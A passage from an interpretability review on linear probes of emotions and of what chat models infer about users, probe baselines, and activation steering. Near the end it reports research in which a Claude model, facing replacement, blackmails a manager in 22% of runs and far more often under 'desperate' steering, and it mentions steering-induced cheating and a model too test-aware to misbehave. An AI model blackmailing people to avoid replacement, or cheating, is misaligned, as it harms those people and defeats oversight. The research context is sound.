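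*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises a different objection, that the vectors may represent situations that correlate with emotions. A "desperate" vector might represent having few options, because people often describe such situations in emotional language. The "terrified" reading rises with a dangerous Tylenol dose, which fits either interpretation. It's hard to tell the two interpretations apart by steering, since adding a representation of having few options could also make a model cheat or blackmail someone.

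Balancing the story topics partly addresses this objection, since even the "calm" stories included setbacks such as a cancelled party or an unwanted change of position on a team. The vectors could still represent how a character sees the situation, for instance as hopeless or manageable. Many psychologists consider such judgments part of what produces an emotion.

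## Reading what the model infers about its user

A chat model may represent facts about its user as well as the user's mood. A user who mentions homework and a curfew is probably a teenager, and this information would help the model predict a suitable reply. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a model makes about its user during a conversation. Researchers look for the user model with the same kind of probe they use for emotions, but the labels describe people, and reliable labels are hard to get.

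### Probes trained on role-played users

The usual method goes back to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues tried to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal representations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had no suitable collection of chats with labeled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write both sides of 13,900 conversations. In a typical instruction, they told the model that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect his gender.

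They added the beginning of a reply after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the residual stream at the last token of this addition, where the model is about to name the attribute. They then fitted a logistic regression probe, called a reading probe, for each category at each layer to separate that category from the others. Age has four categories, so it needs four probes per layer.

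The control probes, which Chen and colleagues built for steering, use the same conversations and labels but take the activation at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer whatever the user asked. The table shows how often each kind of probe, at its best layer, was right on the 20% of conversations held back from training. The last column shows how often the model gave the right category when the user asked for it.

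| Attribute | Categories | Reading probe | Control probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 98% | 96% | 48% |
| Gender | male, female | 94% | 91% | 10% |
| Education | some schooling, high school, college or more | 96% | 93% | 60% |
| Socioeconomic status | lower, middle, upper | 97% | 95% | 41% |

The model scored 10% on gender because it declined to guess in 88% of the conversations. When the researchers made its reply begin with the added sentence, it named the right gender 86% of the time. In one example, the logit lens showed the correct gender in the middle layers and a different prediction in the last two layers.

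The probes' accuracy generally rose with layer depth. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, but Garg later found that wording alone predicts every attribute almost as well. The education probe's 96% accuracy is also suspicious because GPT-4, when the researchers had it check the conversations, could not determine a user's education unless the user stated it. The probe may be detecting habits of the models that wrote the conversations.

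To compare how well the two kinds of probe steer the model, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering toward opposite categories, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the categories. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93 to 100% of the questions with the control probes and 80 to 93% with the reading probes, so the directions that read the attributes best were not the best for changing the answers. In one case, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers steered it toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed that no direct flights existed.

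### The dashboard

Chen and colleagues put the probes into TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows the most likely category for each attribute and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Every attribute starts as "unknown". A user who disagrees with a reading can set the attribute by hand, and the program then steers the model with the control probes and regenerates the answer.

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Labeling everyone an adult woman with a college education would have been right more often, at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

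Participants used the controls to find biases that the researchers had not expected. With socioeconomic status set to low, one participant got an eight-day itinerary for the Maldives instead of the ten-day one they had asked for. Three found that the answers became more detailed when they set gender to male. Five said that seeing the model's inferences about them was uncomfortable, though some participants preferred seeing the user model to having it hidden.

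One man saw the panel identify him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, so the panel had apparently read the model's belief correctly, although the belief was wrong. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) also distinguishes who the user is from who the model believes the user to be, and points out that the belief has no external ground truth. Its method therefore uses the model as its own teacher. It elicits the model's beliefs about the user in a natural conversation, compresses them into a short vector, and trains the system to reconstruct them from that vector alone. Changing the user's inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request.

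### Stated attributes and stereotyped cues

In Chen and colleagues' data, a role-played man may say that he is a father or may only talk about cars, so a correct reading of his gender could come from either the statement or the stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separates these cues using 14,000 conversations built from templates. The simulated user opens with a greeting that may state an attribute ("Hello, I'm a 16-year-old"), then asks for advice in six rounds. The topics are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The 404 stereotyped items come mostly from social science articles.

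They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and trained a probe for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status at each layer. They trained the probes only on greetings, each followed by Chen and colleagues' added sentence. Greetings that stated nothing about the user formed a separate "no information" class. The probes never saw the stereotyped topics in training, so they could not have learned from their labels to link miso soup with Asian users.

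Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the probes with three other measures. The first was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word. They measured it for each group's name after the added sentence and recorded which name had the lowest surprisal. The other two measures were the model's answers to one direct question, such as "What is my race?", and to five indirect questions that call for the same knowledge, such as which books or films represent people from the user's background. They used a keyword search to find which groups the answers mentioned.

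The table covers users who never stated the attribute. Each cell gives the percentage for the listed group at the end of a neutral conversation, then at the end of a stereotyped one.

| Model and group | Probe | Least surprising group | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.8 → 98.4 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Gemma, female | 35.6 → 92.6 | 76.4 → 99.2 | 20.4 → 40.2 |
| Llama, Asian | 0.0 → 24.6 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 2.1 → 25.8 |
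| Llama, Hispanic | 0.0 → 53.8 | 0.4 → 74.8 | 0.0 → 34.3 |
| Llama, female | 0.1 → 20.0 | 100.0 → 99.6 | 18.2 → 20.9 |
| OLMo, female | 0.0 → 0.0 | 16.4 → 74.4 | 9.0 → 15.0 |

When asked directly what they had inferred, the models did not name the group in any of these cases. Someone who checked for stereotyping this way would have concluded that there was none.

The size of a probe's shift also poorly predicted how much the indirect answers changed. Gemma's probe moved almost completely to "Asian" but its indirect answers hardly changed, while Llama's indirect answers changed a lot with a much smaller shift in its probe. This is partly because the keyword search counts only explicit mentions of a group, and Gemma sometimes described a suitable festival, such as Lunar New Year, without naming anyone's ethnicity.

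Surprisal also has a weakness, since one of the groups must always come out as least surprising. Llama favored "female" in every neutral conversation, so surprisal could not register any further shift toward it. For Gemma and Asian users, surprisal and the probe agree. This makes it less likely that the probe was only detecting talk of Asian food, which is a risk with this design. A conversation in which someone asks for miso soup recipes for a friend would test for this more directly.

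Stating an attribute reduced the effect of stereotypes without removing it. When users said they were white but had stereotypically Asian interests, Gemma's probe classified them as Asian in 68% of cases and white in 32%. Llama's probe usually matched the stated race but was less reliable for gender. It classified women with stereotypically male interests as female 55% of the time, compared with 91% in neutral conversations. Stereotypes could also make answers to the direct question less accurate. When users had said they were Black, Gemma repeated this in 72% of neutral conversations. In conversations with stereotypically Hispanic topics, it did so only 18% of the time, though it never called these users Hispanic.

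### Conversations with real people

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, studied real users instead of simulated ones. They used two datasets of conversations whose participants had reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes. PRISM has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations from 1,220 participants in India and the United States.

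They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the activation at the last token of each conversation. They scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a small category counts as much as a large one. If 80% of users are men, a probe that always answers "male" is right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44, the average of 0.89 for men and 0 for women.

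With all categories included, the best probes reached a macro F1 of about 0.4. In some of the later layers, they beat both random guessing and always choosing the largest category, except when predicting education in PRISM from Gemma. In an easier version with two categories of equal size, the best scores were about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 0.33 for always choosing the same category.

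They also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to name each PRISM user's attributes. The table reports micro F1, which here amounts to the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Options | Always choosing the largest category | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 2 | 58.9 | 70.4 | +11.5 |
| Gender | 3 | 49.8 | 58.6 | +8.8 |
| Marital status | 4 | 59.3 | 58.3 | −1.0 |
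| Religion | 4 | 59.9 | 58.8 | −1.1 |
| Age | 3 | 52.8 | 50.5 | −2.3 |
| Ethnicity | 4 | 73.2 | 68.4 | −4.8 |
| Education | 3 | 59.7 | 33.0 | −26.7 |

Kimi did better than random guessing on every attribute except education, but it did better than always guessing the largest category only for gender and English proficiency. It overused common labels such as "male" and "18–34 years old", and never labeled a user as 55 or older. The researchers ran Kimi with its reasoning mode off and did not probe it, so these figures don't show what its activations contain.

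### How a topic can stand in for a group

Even a modest probe score may not mean that the model represents the attribute. Suppose that 40 of 100 younger users talk about looking for a job, but only 10 of 100 older users do. A probe that detects only job searches, and labels everyone else "older", would correctly label 40 younger and 90 older users. Its accuracy would be 65% and its macro F1 0.63, which is close to the best scores on two balanced categories.

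Neplenbroek and colleagues found this kind of substitution in models' advice. They appended questions about salary, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the real conversations and compared the answers. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between two groups averaged $342, whereas individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation was generally the best predictor of the answers. Conversations about job searches led to lower salary recommendations, and younger users have more of these conversations, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them.

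For pairs of PRISM users who had discussed different topics, Gemma's salary recommendations differed by $1,677 on average if they belonged to the same group and by $1,681 if they didn't. For pairs who had discussed the same topic, the differences were $1,483 and $1,508. Topic matters more than group membership in this comparison. But adding topics to the statistical model reduced the influence of the demographic features by only about 15%, so topics account for a limited part of the group differences.

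These results concern advice, and it remains unclear how much the probes relied on topics. Results on the Community Alignment Dataset offer some evidence that they also used other cues. The probes beat the baselines there even though the dataset's organizers supplied the opening message for three-quarters of the conversations, which weakens the link between topic and group.

### Why scores fall with real users

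The drop from above 90% to a macro F1 of 0.4 exaggerates the difference between role-played and real users, because the studies used different models, categories and measures. Chen and colleagues made a narrower comparison by running their existing probes, without further training, on five Reddit comments from each of 3,044 people whose gender was known from their profiles. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for men and women, was 85% for the reading probe and 70% for the control probe, compared with 50% for guessing.

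The drop probably occurs mainly because a role-playing model is instructed to make the attribute show. Real users rarely mention their age or income when they ask about a haircut, and many fit no stereotype. The categories also matter, because a child and a retiree are easy to tell apart, while most users in real collections are adults whose concerns overlap.

Where the probes read may also have contributed. The 2026 probes read the last token of the conversation, apparently without an added sentence about the user, so they resemble control probes more than reading probes. On the Reddit comments, the control probe did much worse than the reading probe. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reading probe carries over better because the added sentence sets the same task for every text.

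### Choosing categories and labels

A probe can only detect the categories its builder chose. Chen and colleagues dropped non-binary users after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. They kept separate probes for male and female, so both readings can be low or both high. *Reading Between the Prompts* includes non-binary users who state their gender, but found no stereotyped topics for them. Broad categories, such as Chen and colleagues' "adult" for everyone from 18 to 64, are easier to predict but less informative.

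Without a "no information" class, a probe that must pick one category will assign a gender to someone who has only said hello. Adding the class may not fix this. Gemma's probe had learned the class only from greetings, and after six neutral rounds it still assigned a gender in 96% of conversations and classified the user as a child in all of them. Training on neutral conversations of various lengths would be a sensible remedy. Steering toward "no information" didn't solve the problem either, since the indirect answers then mentioned the stereotyped group more often.

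Balancing the classes prevents a probe from scoring well by always choosing the largest one, but we can learn little from the resulting score about a population where the classes are unequal. Suppose a probe is right for 70% of users over 55 and 70% of younger ones, and 50 of 1,000 users are over 55. It labels 35 older users correctly and 285 younger ones wrongly, so only 11% of the people it labels as over 55 are. The training and test sets should also contain different people, because the Community Alignment Dataset has about 22 conversations per participant and a probe could otherwise score well by recognizing someone's writing.

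A probe needs separate scores for attributes the user states and attributes the user only implies. Training it on statements and testing it on implied cues, as in *Reading Between the Prompts*, shows whether the two affect the same direction. A probe trained on implied cues may learn stereotypes from its own training data, much as WEAT finds them in word vectors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces an implied attribute without a probe. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights, and the model fills in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style infobox. The paper traces which neurons contribute to the answer "Male".

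Role-played users put no real person's details at risk. Real labels are often sensitive, and displaying one's gender on Reddit is not consent to its use in training a probe. PRISM's creators obtained informed consent and removed identifying details, but this doesn't prevent inference from what remains. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examined this risk with the chat histories of 1,057 people who had also completed a demographic survey. Llama 3.3 70B first filtered out messages that disclosed personal information, then tried to infer each person's attributes from the rest. Any accuracy above chance therefore had to come from messages that had passed the model's own filter.

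## Comparing a probe score with what the text already gives away

Chen and colleagues' probe correctly classified the age group of 98% of the role-played users it had not seen in training, while guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. A probe can beat chance by a wide margin even when the model has inferred nothing about the user, so this gap alone is not strong evidence that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's age.

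A large enough probe can learn almost any rule from vectors that merely identify the words. The text may also reveal the attribute directly, for instance when a user gives away their age by mentioning homework or retirement. Even a network with random weights preserves enough information about its input for a probe to score well.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as adjective or plural noun.

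A control task uses the same words and the same labels but pairs them at random. Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. ELMo can't have learned this pairing, because the researchers made it up afterward. A probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

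selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe with a hidden layer scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task, but it could also memorize most of the arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units greatly reduced this memorization and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably reduce memorization.

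Selectivity also changes the comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on a network that passed ELMo's word vectors through random weights. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, at 96.6% and 96.3%, which alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang conclude from the difference in selectivity that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the layer computes.

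Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the paper, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, prefer to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Labels that are harder to learn take more bits, and this measure requires less tuning of the probe.

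The random labels can follow position instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help when researchers insert it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing positions. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between label and position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and chance is 0.5.

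A control task can detect memorization, but it doesn't show whether the text gives the real label away. For example, a highly selective probe for age may still be responding to the word "homework".

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg addresses this by comparing a probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a set of simple inputs that the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The model computes its activations from that input, so no probe can exceed the true ceiling. The gap between the two is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

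share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The share is 0 for a probe that matches the floor, 1 for one that reaches the ceiling, and negative for one below the floor.

Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. In this artificial task he could compute both reference points exactly. Each study reports an effect and its sampling variance σ², a measure of imprecision. The true effects also vary between studies, with a variance τ² (the heterogeneity) that the model never receives. Each study should be weighted in proportion to 1 / (σ² + τ²), and the probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights.

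Suppose two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4. Without heterogeneity (τ² = 0), the total weight is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. If τ² is 0.5, the total is 1.67 + 1.11 = 2.78. The total weight therefore depends on more than the sampling variances, and the model has to estimate heterogeneity from how widely the reported effects scatter. For this reason, the floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling adds the reported effects.

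Garg then tested the models on noisier studies than those they were trained on. The scores below are R² values for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for.

| | Data like the training data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

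When the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, the best possible score fell too, because noise in the reported effects hides how much the true effects differ. The probe still reached about the same share of the best possible score, so the drop does not show that the representation broke down on unfamiliar data. An emotion probe could score lower on tweets than on stories for a similar reason, since a short tweet may not reveal what its writer felt.

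Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises. If both sampling variances were 10, the total weight would be 0.20 without heterogeneity and 0.19 with a τ² of 0.5. Anyone who knew the sampling variances could predict the total weight almost perfectly, so even a very high probe score would not show that the model had estimated heterogeneity. Noisier data raise the floor and lower the ceiling, but in this experiment most of the lost headroom came from the lower ceiling.

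A steady share of headroom doesn't mean the model coped well. The largest model's prediction error was twelve times higher on the noisier data, rising from 1.03 to 2.08 times the error of an ideal estimator that knows the heterogeneity. Garg did not compute the error of an ideal estimator without that knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the increase the model could have avoided.

Probes with different raw scores can also capture similar shares of the headroom. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a statistic that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced. On one dataset, the probe scored 0.81 against a floor of 0.60 from sequencing depth alone, capturing 57% of the headroom. On another, it scored 0.57 against a floor of 0.13, capturing 52%.

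### The user-attribute probes

As a baseline for Chen and colleagues' probes, Garg trained a classifier on the wording of the same role-played conversations, without using a language model. Its inputs were counts of words, adjacent word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, weighted by TF-IDF to reduce the influence of items that occur in most texts.

| Attribute | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
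|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for wording alone, and every control probe scores below the wording classifier. There is so little room to improve on the wording classifier that the normalized share is too unstable to use; for education, a difference of about one point gives a share of −0.24. It's better here to compare the scores directly.

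The user's own messages were enough to predict the attributes, with accuracies from 0.91 to 0.98, which is unsurprising for role-played users.

Garg also trained the wording classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. He attributes the drop partly to differences in the two models' style. That is plausible for age and status, because a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations did better, at 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, such a classifier reached only 0.77, so Llama-2-Chat's conversations probably contain fewer clues to it.

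Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model. The conversations can't show whether it does, because a model with a detailed picture of its user and a simple word counter would both do well on them. The reading probe's result on real Reddit comments is more promising, since words typical of role-played men and women may not be typical of real ones, but Garg did not compute a floor for those comments.

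### Which other claims held up

Garg applied the same test to three more claims: that Llama-2 represents where places are (based on probes by Gurnee and Tegmark), that a model trained on Othello moves represents the board, and that models represent whether a statement is true (from Marks and Tegmark). For these, he set the ceiling to 1 and calculated the shares before rounding the scores.

| Claim | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
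|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, yours or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

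The claim about geography held up for the whole world but not for New York. The spelling of a place name reveals a surprising amount about its location, but the worldwide probe predicted location much better than spelling alone. In New York, where names often include a borough or a number, spelling alone did about as well as the probe.

For Othello, the baseline guessed each disc's color from who had placed it, ignoring any later flips. A linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline. The probe for "mine" and "yours" did far better, so the model does represent the effect of captures, relative to the player whose turn it is.

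For truth, the evidence is weaker within the datasets of number comparisons, where the wording of the numbers predicted the labels with 97 to 99% accuracy and left the probes little room to do better. The transfer to Spanish–English translations is much stronger evidence, because the wording classifier did no better than chance there. But a probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another did not transfer to "smaller than" statements, scoring 0.07 with Llama-2-13B and 0.55 with Llama-2-70B.

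### What the comparison cannot settle

The floor depends on what the researcher counts as a simple input. In Othello, a floor based on the square's position and the move number was 0.62. Adding information about the last four moves raised it to 0.66, and a full record of placements raised it to 0.80. As the floor rose, the share of headroom recovered by a nonlinear probe for black and white fell from 72% to 68% and then to 45%. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when there is no obvious choice.

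A text baseline trained on fewer labels than the probe would make the probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a text-only toxicity classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 with 500 labeled texts and 0.90 with about 5,000.

For most real data, researchers can only estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better. In the meta-analysis task, Garg also estimated the ceiling with linear methods alone and got 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. A linear probe with a score of 0.60 then appeared to recover 95% of the headroom. Setting the ceiling to 1, as he did for the published language-model probes, may understate the share recovered, because nobody can predict every label perfectly if people disagree about some of them.

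A probe that scores no better than a text-only baseline doesn't show that the model lacks the information. If every sad story in a test contains the word "sad", a word counter and a careful reader will score the same, but the reader may also recognize sadness in stories without that word.

Conditional probing can help when the two scores are close. The researcher trains a probe on the simple inputs and the activations together, then checks whether it beats one trained on the simple inputs alone. When the simple input was the record of Othello placements, adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white and raised it by 0.18 for "mine" and "yours". The gain still depends on the headroom. In the meta-analysis task, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the noisier data, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

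### Checks for an emotion probe

The easiest check is a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses the words in a text but not their order. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a good way to build one for a safety probe. The paper tests single words, words plus adjacent pairs, short character sequences, and text length alone, then uses the best result as the baseline. The baseline should use the same labels and the same training and test texts as the probe.

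*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) makes this comparison for ten emotions in Llama 3.2 3B. The best probe classified 63.6% of the test descriptions correctly and a TF-IDF classifier 54.6%, where chance is 10%. Much of the probe's score can therefore be obtained from the words alone, which is unsurprising given descriptions like "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion". With 800 test descriptions, the nine-point gap is unlikely to be luck. It is about 20% of the difference between the TF-IDF score and perfect accuracy. The highest achievable accuracy must be below 100%, because some categories, such as "angry" and "furious", overlap.

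How much the words reveal varies by concept. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.83 for a text-only classifier and 0.97 for a method that uses activations, and attributes the difference to phrases like "not bad". In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes in Gemma 3 12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B.

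A harder test uses texts whose words are misleading or uninformative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) applied this test to probes that predict which kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and the text-only baselines about 62%.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. In one, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawals. Each scene has a neutral version with the same people and objects. In the neutral version of this one, the fund has grown. An existing emotion classifier identified the right emotion for 5.2% of the emotional scenes, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words.

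As with Hollowell's stories, the remaining words still carried clues. A standard sentiment word list separated the scenes from their twins, because words like "died" and "violations" were more common in the emotional versions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 on scenes of this kind. The paper rules out keyword lists as an explanation, but a classifier trained on the scenes' own vocabulary would be a stronger baseline, because it could learn that "withdrawal" signals trouble.

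Holding out whole topics makes such clues less useful. Keeman's scenes cover six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal, caregiving and inheritance, and each kind appears with all eight emotions. A researcher can train the probe on five kinds and test it on the sixth, keeping each scene and its twin on the same side of the split. If accuracy falls sharply, the probe probably relied on the subject matter, but the baseline needs the same test because the headroom may have changed too.

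Testing on a new dataset changes the writing style and the labelers as well as the topics. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built directions for eight emotions from GoEmotions comments and applied them to tweets. A classifier given only the eight scores told positive tweets from negative ones with 88.7% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 90.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. The classifier did use labeled tweets to learn how to combine the scores.

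They also ran a stricter test, applying classifiers trained on movie reviews or tweets to 20,000 Amazon reviews without retraining. These classifiers combined the emotion readings with the model's own preference for answering "positive" or "negative". They beat the model's unaided answers but did not consistently beat classifiers that used the model's preference alone. The emotion readings were informative but added little to what the model's output already contained.

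The last comparison is with random directions. Sentiment affects activations in many directions, so readings along eight random ones would also predict it to some extent. Khan and colleagues trained comparison classifiers on random directions for this reason. If an emotion direction were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of outperforming 50 random directions.

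Random directions can be too weak a baseline, because activations tend to vary mostly along a few directions that a random one will largely miss. A stricter control is to shuffle the emotion labels among the training texts and recompute the direction. Shuffling only within each topic also tests whether the direction tracks topic rather than emotion. If most of the grief passages are about funerals, most of the passages labeled "grief" after shuffling will still be about funerals. A direction that detects only funerals will then do no better than one computed from the shuffled labels.

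## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers use steering and ablation to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads. A strong enough change in almost any direction will alter what the model writes, so a change in the output means little until we know how strong the intervention was and what the researchers compared it with.

### How strong a change, and where

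Khan and colleagues steered two small Qwen2.5 models with this formula, where h is a token's activation and v is the direction:

h′ = h + s × η × |h| × v / |v|

The sign s is +1 to add the direction and −1 to subtract it, and η is the size of the change as a fraction of the activation's length. With η = 0.05, an activation of length 100 moves by 5 units and turns by at most 3 degrees. Scaling matters because activations differ in length between layers and models, so a change of 5 units could be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another.

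Other studies define strength differently. Sofroniew and colleagues set it as a fraction of the average activation length at each layer. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a unit-length direction by 8 times the root mean square of the activation's entries. The root mean square is the activation's length divided by the square root of the number of entries, so in Llama 3.2 3B, whose activations have 3,072 entries, the resulting vector is about 14% as long as the activation. Choi and Weber add a vector of length 1 regardless of the activation's length.

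| Experiment | Size of each change | Where the researchers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B | 1%, 2.5% or 5% of activation length | One layer, every token of the text to classify |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude, blackmail and coding | Up to 10% | Throughout the test |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude, preferences | 50% | Middle layers, tokens that name an activity |
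| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | About 14% | Ten layers, last token of the user's message |
| Choi and Weber, Llama 3 70B | Fixed length of 1 | Three layers, every token |

A "strength" from one row therefore can't be compared with one from another, and the effects of steering several layers add up. Choi and Weber found that steering a large share of the layers always made the output incoherent, and they chose the three layers where the accuracy of their joy–anger probe rose most from the layer before. Khan and colleagues chose one layer per model by how well the emotion directions separated the emotions in two datasets. They did not look at accuracy on the sentiment task they later tested, so they could not have picked the layer to improve that result.

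### Steering Claude's stated preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether emotion vectors affect which tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities and had the model choose between two at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They read each choice from the logits of "A" and "B" at the start of the answer, then converted the choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

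They then split the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector at the tokens naming each activity in only one half. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points wins 77% of its contests against one that previously had the same score, and an activity that loses 303 points wins 15%.

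Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how closely its unsteered readings had followed the model's preferences. This is better evidence than two striking examples because it shows that the readings can be used to predict which vectors will change the model's choices, and in which direction. But the steering was very strong, at half the typical activation length. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words for a harmless task may also change how the model interprets the task, a possibility the researchers investigated.

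### Steering toward blackmail and cheating

The blackmail experiments used much smaller changes. In one version of the Alex scenario described earlier, the manager with the secret affair is in charge of replacing the model with a new AI system. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was too aware of being tested to ever choose blackmail. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. The table shows the rates at a steering strength of 0.05.

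| Emotion vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

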